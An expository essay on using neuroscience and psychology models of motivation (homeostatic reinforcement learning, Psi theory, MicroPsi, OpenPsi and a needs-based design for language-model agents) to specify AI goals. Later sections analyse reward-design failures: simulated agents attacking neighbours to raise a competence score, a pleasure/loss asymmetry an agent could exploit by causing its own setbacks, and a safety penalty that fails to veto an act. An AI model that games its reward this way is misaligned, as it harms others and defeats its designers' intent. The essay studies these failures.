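# Can models of motivation drawn from neuroscience specify an AI's goals without neuron-level detail?

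## What it means to specify a motivation, and at what level of detail

In psychology and neuroscience, motivation covers the processes that give an animal its goals and determine how hard it works for them, such as hunger, thirst, curiosity and the wish for company. Researchers have described these processes for more than a century, first in words and later in equations, wiring diagrams and computer simulations. These descriptions interest AI researchers because an artificial agent also needs goals, and someone has to write them in a form a machine can run. It is unclear how much biological detail that form must include. A good theory of needs and rewards may be enough, or motivation may depend on details of the neurons that such a theory leaves out.

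Hunger is a convenient example to think with, because researchers have described it at every level of detail from plain words to single cells.

### Needs, urges, drives and rewards

A need is a variable that an agent must keep near a target value, called the set point. For hunger, the variable is the body's supply of energy. Homeostasis means keeping such variables within a viable range rather than maximizing them, so a well-fed animal stops eating. An urge signals the gap between a need and its set point to the rest of the agent, weighted by how much the gap matters. An animal that is a little short of food and badly short of water has urges to eat and to drink, and the urge to drink should take priority.

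"Drive" often means an inborn tendency to seek or avoid something, but in the mathematical models it means one number that sums up how far all the needs are from their set points. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Clark Hull. That paper uses "need" for a variable's distance from its set point rather than for the variable, so the terms differ slightly from paper to paper.

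Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the total reward it can expect in future, with distant rewards counting for less. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), which applies the method to feeding, gives the quantity to maximise as the expected value of R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …, where R(t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

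The reward function and the value function in this scheme are easy to confuse. The reward function, which an engineer writes, is the rule that turns what happens to the agent into the number that trains it. The value function, which the agent learns through training, estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. For example, eating bread produces reward for an animal, and the smell of a bakery has value once the animal has learned that bread tends to follow.

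Standard reinforcement learning theory does not specify what the reward function should contain. As Yoshida and colleagues point out, the designer decides this in advance. Theories of motivation might fill this gap. For example, a good enough theory of hunger would supply a reward function for an agent that has to keep itself fed.

### Marr's three levels

Most discussions of how much detail a theory needs go back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. *Levels of biological plausibility* (Love, 2020) illustrates these levels with a sorting program. The computational level specifies only the problem, which is to sort a list of numbers in ascending order. The algorithmic level specifies a procedure. Bubble sort keeps swapping neighbours that are out of order, while quicksort splits the list around a chosen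 number and sorts each part. Both return the same list but take different amounts of time. The implementational level describes the machine that runs the procedure.

Many procedures can solve the same problem, and many machines can run the same procedure, so each step down the scheme adds information. Each step up adds concepts instead, such as "ascending order", which is not a property of any transistor.

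The scheme originally had four levels. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio put an extra level between the algorithm and the hardware, for the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and described the levels as nearly independent. Tomaso Poggio recalls in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) that the message of this claim was that a software engineer does not need to know the hardware in great detail. By then he thought it was time to stress the connections between levels again, and he wanted theories of the brain to make predictions at several levels at once.

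Poggio also added learning and evolution to the top of the list. He argued that someone who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can reproduce the ability in a machine without understanding the procedure the machine ends up using. A reward function is this kind of specification. The engineer writes a rule that shapes learning, not the resulting behaviour, which saves a lot of work but means the behaviour can be surprising.

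### Hunger in words, equations, circuits and cells

Marr's levels sort the questions one can ask about a system. A four-step scale of detail also helps in comparing theories of motivation.

A verbal description is a theory stated only in words. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews drive theory, the verbal description that dominated psychology from about 1900 to the 1970s. Drive theory holds that hunger is an unpleasant state that arises when nutrients run low and drives the animal to eat, and that eating is rewarding because it relieves that state. Berridge favours incentive theory, another verbal description, in which food attracts the animal and hunger works mainly by making food and its cues more attractive.

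A functional model states a theory as variables and equations without claiming which cells implement them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned drive theory into such a model in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They define drive as the distance between the body's current state and its set point, and the reward of a meal as how much the meal reduces that distance. The same meal is therefore more rewarding when the animal is hungrier, and eating has negative reward for an overfed animal. In Marr's terms, the model specifies the problem (staying near the set point) and much of the procedure for solving it.

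A circuit model describes types of neuron and the connections between them. For hunger in mammals, the central type is the AgRP neuron, found in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Switching these neurons on makes a sated mouse eat voraciously, although experiments that destroy them have given mixed results, according to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025). A second type, the POMC neuron, has the opposite effect. *Competition between stochastic neuropeptide signals calibrates the rate of satiation* (2023) describes how the two types send competing chemical signals to the same downstream cells, and how the balance between these signals sets how quickly a mouse becomes full. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026) describes how AgRP neurons also reduce the inhibition of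 dopamine neurons, which increases the dopamine response to food. An experimenter can switch each of these parts on or off in a living animal. But many circuit models are diagrams without equations, so they are further from a running program than the functional model, even though they include more biology.

A neuron-level model represents individual neurons. The best example for feeding comes from the fruit fly, for which researchers have a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons, each of which adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires on reaching a threshold. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.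 They could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. The figure is 84% if one large screen, in which most cell types had no effect on the motor neuron, is excluded.

This is by far the most detailed of the four descriptions, but it leaves out internal states such as hunger. As a result, the simulated fly, unlike a real one, responds to sugar in the same way whether it has just eaten or is starving.

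### Neural detail as specification and as evidence

People who argue about whether AI needs neuroscience often have different uses of neuroscience in mind. Neural detail can be part of the specification, meaning the system will not work unless an engineer copies it. It can also be evidence about which of several simpler specifications is right, in which case the engineer can discard it after choosing one.

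The fly simulation relies on its wiring map to specify what its neurons do. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping their overall distribution, and stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons again. The motor neuron responded in 1 of 100 shuffled simulations, whereas it had responded every time with the true map. A model meant to predict what particular neurons do therefore needs the map. But an engineer who only wanted a device that extends a tube when it detects sugar could write that rule in a line of code, without the map.

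An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers shows how neurons can be used as evidence. In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used light to switch on one type of neuron at a time in fed and starved flies. Switching on the sugar-sensing neurons, or either of two types directly downstream of them, made starved flies extend the proboscis more often than fed flies. Switching on the motor neuron produced the same rate in both groups. Hunger seems to amplify the taste signal near its source without changing the motor neuron's effect.

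The two candidate specifications were, roughly, that hunger multiplies the taste signal or that it adds to the motor command. The experiment is evidence against addition and is roughly what one would expect from multiplication. The mouse results also fit multiplication, since stimulating AgRP neurons enlarged the dopamine response to food but did not raise dopamine when no food was there. An engineer can implement the multiplication without modeling the neurons.

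Neural evidence can also bear on what an urge measures. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) found in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* that AgRP neurons respond to predictions of future fasting as well as to depleted stores. This favours a design that computes hunger partly from a forecast, rather than only from the present shortfall of energy. Again, the change to the program is small and does not require modelling neurons.

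Love argues that neural data can help choose between higher-level theories, but only after somebody has thought of them. His example is a study of how people learn categories. One model compared each new item with remembered examples, and the other compared it with an average of the category. Behaviour alone did not favour either model. Brain scans matched the remembered-examples model better, but in Love's view the scans could not have suggested either model.

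That seems right about the scans but too strong as a general rule. Until the late 1980s, Berridge and his colleagues assumed that wanting a food and liking it went together. Then they found that rats stripped of nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food but still made the facial movements that signal pleasure when they tasted something sweet. The words "wanting" and "liking" already existed, but the idea that they name separate processes, which a designer might have to build separately, came from laboratory work.

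### Four tests of a description

A description of motivation can break down at several points on the way to a working goal system, and getting past one of them does not guarantee the next. Four tests keep these points apart:

1. The program test: can someone write the description as a program without inventing its core?
2. The behaviour test: does the program, once it runs, behave as the theory implies?
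3. The intervention test: does it predict what animals or people do when an experimenter interferes with them?
4. The goal test: does an agent trained with it end up with the goal its designers intended?

Verbal drive theory fails the program test. A programmer who tried to implement it would have to decide how fast the unpleasantness grows with the shortfall, whether hunger and thirst add together, and how far ahead the animal looks. They would also have to tie the word "food" to a signal the agent can compute. The theory specifies none of this, and these choices largely determine what the program does. Keramati and Gutkin made the choices explicitly, so their functional model passes the test.

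The theory also passes the behaviour test. In a simulation of 100,000 agents that started 30 units away from the set point, the average agent drifted back to it, and none ever strayed more than 61 units. But the theory holds in general only if the agents discount future rewards, a condition that would be hard to guess from the verbal version. Without discounting, every rise in drive cancels against a later fall, so a route that passes through near-starvation scores exactly as well as a direct one that ends in the same place.

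A model of motivation that fits ordinary behavior may still fail to predict the effects of an intervention. Taste, swallowing and nourishment normally occur together, so many models fit what animals do. A feeding tube separates nourishment from the other two. If reward were simply a fall in drive, nutrients delivered straight to the stomach would be as rewarding as a meal, but they are not. Berridge cites studies in which rats would not press a bar for such nutrients, and others in which they pressed only enough to get about 30% of their normal calories.

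Keramati and Gutkin therefore compute reward from the agent's estimate of nourishment, which it bases on taste and smell, while the body's real state changes with what it receives. When a tube bypasses the tongue, the estimate stays at zero and the agent gets no reward. With this addition, the model reproduces an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work for water delivered by mouth but not through a tube.

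The amended model still has trouble explaining another experiment that Berridge describes, in which dogs received a full day's calories through a vein, kept eating their usual amount of food, and soon became obese. In the model, calories that arrive by vein still move the body to its set point, and eating beyond the set point is punishing, so it seems the dogs should have eaten less.

The fly simulation, by contrast, passes the program test comfortably, because its connections come from the map and the researchers chose only one free parameter. It also does well under intervention, since many of its successes came from switching neurons on or off. The goal test does not apply, because nothing in the simulation learns and, without hunger, there is no goal for an agent to acquire.

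The goal test applies to the functional model, and the taste estimate that let the model account for tube feeding now causes a problem. Saccharin is sweet but has no calories. An agent that overestimates the nourishment in anything sweet will earn reward from saccharin and keep seeking it while its energy runs down. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why real animals like saccharin, and the error makes the model a better model of animals. A designer who wanted an agent to keep itself fed would have to remove the error, which a faithful copy of an animal's hunger would include.

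## Psi theory and MicroPsi: needs and urges written as a program

Keramati and Gutkin's equations cover bodily needs such as food and water. People also seek company, mastery of hard tasks and some idea of what will happen next. Psi theory, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg developed over about forty years, treats these wishes like hunger. Each is a need whose satisfaction falls over time, and each of the agent's goals is either a situation that satisfies a need or a step towards such a situation.

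Little of the theory appeared in English, and other researchers could not easily experiment with Dörner's programs. From 2003, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach rebuilt it as MicroPsi, a software framework for agents that live in simulated worlds. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which compares several programs meant to model a whole mind, finds that MicroPsi has the most detailed account of where goals come from. MicroPsi is therefore a good case for seeing how much of a motivational theory can be kept when it is written as code, and how much the programmer has to invent.

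### Needs and urges

Bach, in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (2012), sorts MicroPsi's needs into three groups:

- Physiological needs, mainly food, water and physical integrity, which means freedom from damage.
- Social needs. Other agents satisfy the need for affiliation by showing acceptance or affection. The agent satisfies the need for "internal legitimacy" itself, by keeping to norms it has absorbed.
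- Cognitive needs: competence (a word that covers several different quantities), the reduction of uncertainty, and aesthetics, which draws the agent towards order and towards certain sights, such as some landscapes.

Bach treats survival as an abstraction and leaves it off the list of needs. An agent that eats, drinks and avoids injury will usually survive anyway. The needs all act at once, so an agent can care about company while it is still hungry, whereas in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy it would have to satisfy its hunger first.

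Every need has the same set of parameters. For a need with set point v, current value c and weight w, the weighted urge is

w × |v − c|

The remaining parameters describe how the need changes. Decay is how fast the need drifts from its set point when nothing happens. Gain is how much satisfaction a good event brings, and loss is how large a penalty a bad event brings.

Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, built a small society of Psi agents and published nearly all of their formulas. They picture each need as a leaky tank. The program subtracts a fixed leak from the tank's level at every time step, and the weighted urge is

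n = w × max(0, set point − current level)

This formula resembles Bach's but treats excess differently. An agent that has eaten too much has an urge to return to its set point under Bach's formula but no urge under this one. The theory specifies only that an urge is proportional to the deviation, so a programmer could implement either formula.

### From urges to goals

An urge alone does not determine what the agent should do about it, so in Psi theory the agent learns this from pleasure and displeasure signals. A need produces pleasure when it moves towards its set point and displeasure when it moves away, in proportion to the size of the change over a short interval. Keramati and Gutkin define reward in nearly the same way, as the fall in drive. The main difference is that they combine all the needs into one number before computing the reward, while Psi theory keeps a separate signal for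 each need.

Bach's lecture slides, *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (2016), show how these signals attach urges to situations. When a thirsty agent comes across a spring and drinks, its water need moves towards its set point. This produces pleasure, which strengthens a link between the thirst urge and the memory of the spring, making the spring a goal. Displeasure creates links to situations that the agent will try to avoid. The program also works backwards through its record of what happened before the drink and strengthens the links in it, so that the route to the spring can serve as a plan the next time the agent is thirsty. Psi theory calls the combination of an urge and a goal, here thirst and the spring, a motive.

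Volkmer and Alsabah's agents live on a map of hexagonal tiles and store a score for each tile and each need. A signal of strength s changes the score of a tile d steps away by

s × max(0, (4 − d) / 4)

If a meal produces a signal of 0.4, the tile where the agent ate gains 0.4, the neighbouring tiles gain 0.3, and tiles four or more steps away gain nothing. The scores fade with time.

### One decision with numbers

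Several motives can be active at once, but only one controls what the agent does. Bach, Bauer and Vuine (2007), in *MicroPsi*, say that the choice depends on the strength of the urge and on the probability of satisfying it. Volkmer and Alsabah turn this into arithmetic. For each plan, the program multiplies every weighted urge n by the satisfaction the agent expects the plan to bring for that need, and adds up the results. It then adds a bonus for urgency, for example when food is lying close by, and multiplies the total by a confidence factor:

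motive strength = (Σ n × expected satisfaction + urgency) × (½ competence + ½ success probability)

"Competence" here is the current level in the agent's competence tank, and the success probability comes from the agent's past attempts at the plan.

Suppose an agent is short of both energy and certainty. Its set points are all 1, its energy is 0.7 and its certainty is 0.3. The weights, 2 for energy and 1 for certainty, come from the simulation, and the other numbers are made up for illustration. The agent can walk to a place where it has found food before, which works 90% of the time, or explore unknown ground, which works 60% of the time. Each plan offers 0.5 of the need it serves and nothing else, neither is urgent, and the agent's competence is 0.6.

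| | Walk to food | Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weighted urge | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Times expected satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Confidence factor | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Motive strength | 0.225 | 0.210 |

The agent goes for food. Its urge for certainty is the stronger of the two, but food is the safer bet.

The result changes if the agent was already exploring. To stop agents from switching back and forth between motives, Volkmer and Alsabah require a rival motive to beat the current one by more than 0.02. Food leads by 0.015, so the agent keeps exploring. If its certainty stays the same and its energy drops to 0.69, food's lead grows to 0.0225 and the agent switches to food.

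The competence term sets how bold an agent is. With competence at 0, food beats exploration by 29%, and with competence at 1 the margin is less than 2%. An agent that has been failing therefore sticks to safe plans, which is the effect Bach assigns to general competence.

A small change to a weight or to the formula can reverse the decision, even when the agent's situation stays the same. If the weight of energy were 1.5 instead of 2, food would score 0.169 and the agent would explore. A later version of MicroPsi, written for conversational agents, squares the shortfall before weighting it. Squaring shrinks small shortfalls proportionally more than large ones, so in this example food would score 0.068 and exploration 0.147.

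### Modulators

Psi theory also has modulators, which adjust how the agent thinks and acts. They include arousal (readiness to act), the resolution level (how much detail goes into perception and planning), the selection threshold, and the rate at which the agent checks its surroundings. The program computes them from the state of the needs. In the later version of MicroPsi, for example, arousal moves towards

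(total urge + total urgency) / limit − 1

where the limit is the largest weight that any need has. Arousal is −1 when nothing is pressing and 1 when both totals are at their limit.

An emotion is a pattern in the modulators, together with pleasure or displeasure, rather than the product of a separate module. Dörner and Starker give anger as an example in *Should successful agents have Emotions?* (2004). A sudden drop in competence raises arousal and lowers the resolution level, so the agent recalls only some of its options, plans roughly, and acts quickly and riskily.

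Modulators in Psi theory don't add or remove needs, but they can change which need the agent serves at a given moment. In the worked decision, the selection threshold, which is a modulator, kept the agent exploring when food had the higher score. This suggests that *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), which adapts the scheme to dialogue, slightly oversimplifies when it states that needs determine what an agent pursues and modulators determine how.

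### What the theory fixes and what the programmers chose

Bach and colleagues describe Psi theory as "largely qualitative". They think this makes it useful for asking how the mind works, but they say that nobody can evaluate the theory without choosing particular algorithms and parameter settings, and that Dörner's own programs leave most of these choices unspecified. The table shows the theory alongside one set of choices.

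| Part | Psi theory and MicroPsi | Volkmer and Alsabah |
|---|---|---|
| List of needs | Physiological, social and cognitive needs | Pain avoidance, energy, affiliation, certainty, competence |
| Weights | Needs differ in importance | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, in the same order |
| Decay | Needs run down and require regular satisfaction | Drawn at random for each agent, from a distribution found by trial and error |
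| Size of rewards | Proportional to the change in the need | Set by hand, with the most competence for a successful attack |
| Selection threshold | Varies with urgency and between individuals | Fixed at 0.02 |
| Plans | The agent builds them from memory | Hard-coded |

On the program test, this is a clear improvement on verbal drive theory. Volkmer and Alsabah did not have to invent the structure in the left-hand column: needs with set points, urges, learning signals and competition between motives. But the worked decision depended on the kind of number that appears only in the right-hand column.

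These numbers are not based on neural data. When Volkmer and Alsabah do appeal to evidence, to justify making bad memories fade faster than good ones, it comes from psychology. Neurons do feature often in Psi theory. In *Das Leben von Ψ*, Dörner, Schaub and Detje build all of the agent's memory from one element, a "theoretical" neuron, and in *PSI*, Dorner and Guss (2013) relate the theory to specific brain areas. MicroPsi arranges its units into "quads", whose four kinds of link mean "leads to", "comes from", "has part" and "is part of". But a quad is a format for storing knowledge, and it does not determine how much weight hunger should get relative to loneliness.

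The design choice closest to neural detail is in the later version of MicroPsi, which spreads each reward over time along the curve t × e^(−t²/2). The curve rises quickly and then tails off, roughly as neurotransmitter release does, but the developers borrowed only that general shape.

Bach's work on personality shows that behaviour only loosely constrains the model's settings. Personality psychologists describe people on five dimensions, and Bach proposes to reproduce each by adjusting the weights, gains, losses and decay rates of the needs. A neurotic agent, for example, has high loss and high decay on competence and certainty, so it reacts strongly to failure and constantly needs reassurance. For openness, the 2012 paper combines high decay on competence and certainty with high gains. The 2016 slides leave out the decay and instead give the agent a strong gain from reducing uncertainty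 and more skill at doing so. Both are sensible guesses, and choosing between them would require measurements of people.

### Playing against people on an island

The Bamberg group used a computer game to compare its agents with people. The player steers a robot around an island and collects lumps of fuel called nucleotides, while keeping the robot fed, watered and undamaged. A human player looks after the robot's needs from outside, whereas the Psi program plays as the robot and has those needs itself.

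In *PSI plays "island"* (1999), Detje had 29 people play for an hour and paid them according to how many nucleotides they collected. Detje also ran the Psi program 19 times, for 300 cycles each. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | People | Psi |
|---|---|---|
| Locations visited (of 45) | 31.1 (7.3) | 29.4 (5.9) |
| Nucleotides collected (of 80) | 39.0 (10.0) | 41.8 (17.7) |
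| Objects approached | 161.2 (28.9) | 150.0 (44.3) |

The averages are close, although the number of nucleotides collected varied much more among the Psi runs. But Psi moved from place to place much more than people did and manipulated far fewer objects, while people preferred to examine what was in front of them. The close match also depends on treating 300 cycles as equivalent to an hour of play, since a longer run would presumably have found more nucleotides.

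Dörner and Starker report a later experiment with 20 people and 20 Psi agents, in which each person played for two hours. The experiment compared the two groups on eight measures, including successful and unsuccessful moves, breakdowns of the robot, and nuggets collected. The agents' "personalities" differed in settings such as how steeply arousal rises as a need grows. The canonical correlation between the agents and the people was 0.88. This measures how closely two sets of variables are related, and 1 would be a perfect match.

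That figure is high, but it is hard to tell how strongly it supports Psi theory, because the counts range from a few breakdowns to hundreds of more routine events, and any program that plays the game competently might show a similar profile. A comparison with a rival program, such as one with hunger and thirst but no need for certainty, would have shown how much of the match was due to Psi theory.

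To test whether the modulators are useful, Dörner and Starker ran the same 20 agents again with arousal and resolution level fixed at a medium value. The agents with working modulators collected many more nuggets (t = 14.6) and broke down much less often (t = −8.0). They also visited fewer places and manipulated more objects successfully. The modulators clearly matter to this program on this island, but it is less clear that an agent needs them in general, because a different fixed setting, tuned to the island, might have done well too.

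Both studies are behaviour tests. Freezing the modulators changed only the program, and neither study intervened on the human players to see whether Psi could predict the result. A future study could, for example, make the island unpredictable halfway through the game and check whether people and agents became more cautious by similar amounts.

### OpenPsi and the agents that attacked their neighbours

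OpenPsi is a version of Psi theory for OpenCog, a framework for building general AI that Ben Goertzel leads. In *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) formalised part of the theory, borrowed some technical ideas from MicroPsi, and simulated how an agent's emotions develop. They compared the results with the psychologist Marc Lewis's theory, in which a trigger sets off an emotion that amplifies itself and then stabilises, and found "hints" of these phases. In a companion paper, *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2013) used the model to control a virtual robot in a game world inspired by Minecraft, and concluded that the robot's emotions fitted the circumstances "quite well" in three scenarios.

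These are fairly weak tests. Many systems with feedback show a trigger, a build-up and a plateau, and an emotion can seem to fit a situation without arising the way a person's would. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), written by OpenCog's own developers, calls this line of work "in some ways crude and oversimplified", but defends it as a way to connect emotions to the rest of a cognitive system. Frank Ritter, who edited the series in which Bach's 2009 book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* appeared, likewise presents the book's models as theoretical explorations, not validated models of cognition.

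Volkmer and Alsabah's simulation shows more about what can go wrong when someone writes down a list of needs. They ran three scenarios nine times each. Early in the runs, some agents had every need satisfied except competence. A successful attack raised competence more than any other action did, so these agents attacked members of their own group standing next to them. The attacks lowered their affiliation, and some victims fought back, so the agents soon switched to healing each other, which raised affiliation.

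After that, most agents settled into pairs. Two friends would repeatedly exchange information near a food source, pausing only when one got hungry. Volkmer and Alsabah suggest changing the social actions so that agents spend less time with their best friends. They could not explain why the agents exchanged information about locations much more often than about other agents, since the two actions were about equally rewarding.

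Relations between groups depended heavily on the agents' starting opinion of strangers from the other group, a number that has nothing to do with Psi theory. On a scale from −1 to 1, a starting opinion of around −0.9 led to friendly contact between the groups in only four of the nine runs. A starting opinion of around −0.5 led to much more friendly contact and less fighting.

This is only a partial test of the goals, because the agents learned what to expect from ready-made plans and did not learn new behaviour. Still, they pursued competence as the program defined it, and under that definition hitting a neighbour was the best available option. An agent that learned freely from the pleasure signals might find stranger options. Suppose pleasure is the rise in a need's satisfaction multiplied by a gain factor, and displeasure is the fall multiplied by a loss factor. If the gain factor is 1.5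 and the loss factor is 0.5, satisfaction that falls by 0.2 and then recovers produces 0.1 of displeasure and 0.3 of pleasure. An agent trained to maximise pleasure minus displeasure could therefore raise its score by causing its own setbacks and recovering from them.

### Hard-wired needs and the case for modelling function

In *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents* (2014), Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich object that MicroPsi's needs are "all hard-wired", including the social and cognitive ones. Their own model draws on Freud's theory of drives and the work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. In it, every motivation starts from a bodily tension, such as that of an empty stomach, and the agent builds more complex goals out of social rules and its memories of what relieved the tension.

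This approach to deriving the wish for company mostly changes which parts have to be written by hand, though a derivation would be more satisfying than putting the wish in directly. Someone still has to list the bodily sources (the model has four separate sexual drives besides the organs of self-preservation) and choose the parameter that converts each tension into a motivational intensity between 0 and 1.

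Bach accepts that the needs are hard-wired and sees an advantage in it. In his view, an agent with fixed needs and learned goals can be flexible about what it pursues and still behave in ways that evolution would have favoured.

The list of needs is harder to defend. Bach and colleagues propose that a modeller should add a need only if the existing ones cannot produce the required variety of goals. They use this rule to reject a separate urge for social power, because competence at gaining affiliation could serve the same purpose. The later version of MicroPsi nevertheless includes a need for status, as well as needs for justice, nurturing and others, while Dorner and Guss use only five needs. The rule is a reasonable heuristic, but different lists can produce much the same behaviour. Laboratory evidence could help, as it did when Berridge and his colleagues found that wanting and liking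 can occur separately.

Bach's argument for leaving out the neurons starts from emotion. Most models, according to Bach, describe which emotional states a system can have, what triggers them and how they show. Bach asks how a system can have an emotion in the first place, and suggests that having one is a way of processing information. If that is right, a program whose modulators function as a person's do has what is essential to emotion, whatever it runs on. Despite their other objections, Schaat and colleagues agree, comparing motivational intensity to money, whose physical form is irrelevant to what it does.

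The argument is persuasive about specification, since nothing in MicroPsi would work better if its needs were made of simulated cells. It is less helpful for finding the right functions. For example, the motive formula multiplies the urge by the expected satisfaction, which agrees with the fly experiments in which hunger seemed to amplify the taste of sugar. But it adds urgency instead of multiplying by it, and none of the island games or simulations tested whether urgency works this way in animals or people.

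## Giving needs to language-model agents

Dörner's island agents could run out of fuel, but a conversational agent built on a large language model has no body to maintain and mostly writes sentences. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Anna Mikeda and Ben Goertzel therefore keep Psi theory's structure of needs, urges and modulators but replace the bodily needs with conversational ones: competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity (closeness to this particular user), legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. The agent should keep each need near a target rather than maximise it, because an agent that maximised nurturing, for example, would never stop fussing over its user.

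Most conversational agents have no such variables, and any goals they have come from training and a prompt. This makes them an awkward case for theories of motivation, because a language model can write convincingly about feeling lonely or curious whether or not anything in the program corresponds to those words.

### Ten stages from a message to a reply

Mikeda and Goertzel describe a ten-stage cycle. The table follows one of their examples, a meditation guide called CompanionAgent, through a session with a student who arrives in distress.

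| Stage | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The program picks out signs of distress and recalls recent sessions |
| 2. Need estimation | Pressure on nurturing, affinity and competence rises sharply |
| 3. Modulation | Arousal and resolution level go up, and attention turns outward to the student |
| 4. Feeling | The program labels its own state "concern" |
| 5. Appraisal | It tags the situation as distress and notes which needs are at stake |
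| 6. Candidate generation | It lists possible acts, such as empathising, guiding the student's breathing or staying silent |
| 7. Scoring and selection | It chooses to empathise and then guide the breathing |
| 8. Execution | It carries out the chosen act |
| 9. Outcome evaluation | The student responds well, so the program becomes more likely to choose this act in similar situations |
| 10. Governor | The motivational state moves part of the way towards its new value |

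Modulation comes before appraisal, so an agent with high arousal may interpret a message differently from a calm agent. The program chooses an abstract act, such as "empathise", before it produces text. Someone who later wants to know why the agent stayed silent can look up which needs favoured silence, instead of asking the language model for an explanation.

A second example, ResearchAgent, runs the same cycle but gives more weight to competence, curiosity and reducing uncertainty. When a user asks it to summarize the literature on memory and sleep, the request is so broad that the need to reduce uncertainty dominates, so the agent asks a clarifying question before it searches.

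### Computing an urge

The urge for each need is

u = ω × φ(t − n)

where ω is the importance of the need, t is its target, n is its current value, and φ is a curve, perhaps S-shaped, that lets large gaps count for disproportionately more than small ones.

Mikeda and Goertzel call n a deficit, but an agent built with that definition would feel weaker urges as its shortages got worse. Suppose the target deficit for affiliation is 0.1. As the actual deficit grows from 0.2 to 0.8, t − n falls from −0.1 to −0.7, and the urge for affiliation weakens. The formula only makes sense if n is a level, like the level in Volkmer and Alsabah's leaky tanks. The meditation example supports this reading, since it counts a positive change in a need as a success.

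Two problems remain after this correction. The most common S-shaped curve, the logistic function, equals 0.5 when the gap is zero, so a fully satisfied need would still produce half its maximum urge unless the programmer shifts the curve. Like Volkmer and Alsabah's formula, this one does nothing to correct an excess. The accompanying text describes a band with an upper limit, which should stop the agent from fussing over its user, but a programmer would have to add that limit to the formula.

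### Choosing an act

The agent has a fast way of choosing, which responds to the most pressing need, and a slow way, which weighs each candidate act against all of its goals. It blends the two:

preference = λ × fast preference + (1 − λ) × slow preference

The blend λ, the weight on the fast path, is a logistic function of urgency plus arousal minus the need for careful thought, each with its own coefficient. In the meditation example, the fast path favours empathising alone, and the slow path favours empathising followed by breathing guidance. Suppose the fast path gives these acts scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and the slow path gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the combined scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so the agent adds the breathing guidance. If the student is in crisis and λ rises to 0.8, the scores become 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent only empathises. The two acts tie at λ = 0.6, so the coefficients,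 which the implementer has to choose, can determine whether the agent adds the guidance.

The slow path scores each act with a rule that has two kinds of input, both between 0 and 1. Considerations (C) are reasons for the act and discouragements (D) are reasons against it. With p considerations for a goal of weight w, the rule is

score = Σ w × (C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₚ)^(1/p) × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × …

where the sum runs over the goals. Take one goal with a weight of 1 and considerations of 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is 0.36, and its square root, the geometric mean, is 0.6. A discouragement of 0.5 halves this to 0.3. The ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.65, so the geometric mean makes little difference here, but it is much harsher on an act that fails badly in one respect. Considerations of 0.9 and 0.04 average 0.47, while their geometric mean is only 0.19.

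Mikeda and Goertzel want a strong discouragement, especially one about safety, to work almost like a veto. But in their formula, a discouragement reduces only the term for its own goal. Suppose nurturing, competence and legitimacy each have a weight of 1. One act scores 0.9 on nurturing and 0.8 on competence, but a discouragement of 1, the maximum, reduces its legitimacy score to 0, so it totals 1.7. A harmless act that scores 0.5 on all three goals totals 1.5, so the agent chooses the first act. An implementer can fix this by applying safety discouragements to the whole sum, or by repeating them under every goal.

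The rule also does not specify how w relates to the urges. If w is fixed, a sudden rise in the need for nurturing affects the slow path only indirectly, for example through the list of candidate acts.

The list of candidate acts is also underspecified. It comes from stored patterns, logical inference, memory and a language model's suggestions, but Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they specify what this stage does more than how it does it. The scoring rule can't select a good act that isn't on the list, and someone must also decide how to arrive at numbers like 0.9 and 0.4.

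### MetaMo's stability condition

The tenth stage comes from MetaMo, a framework that Lian and Goertzel presented in 2025. MetaMo treats an agent's goals and modulators as a single state and requires each update F to satisfy

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

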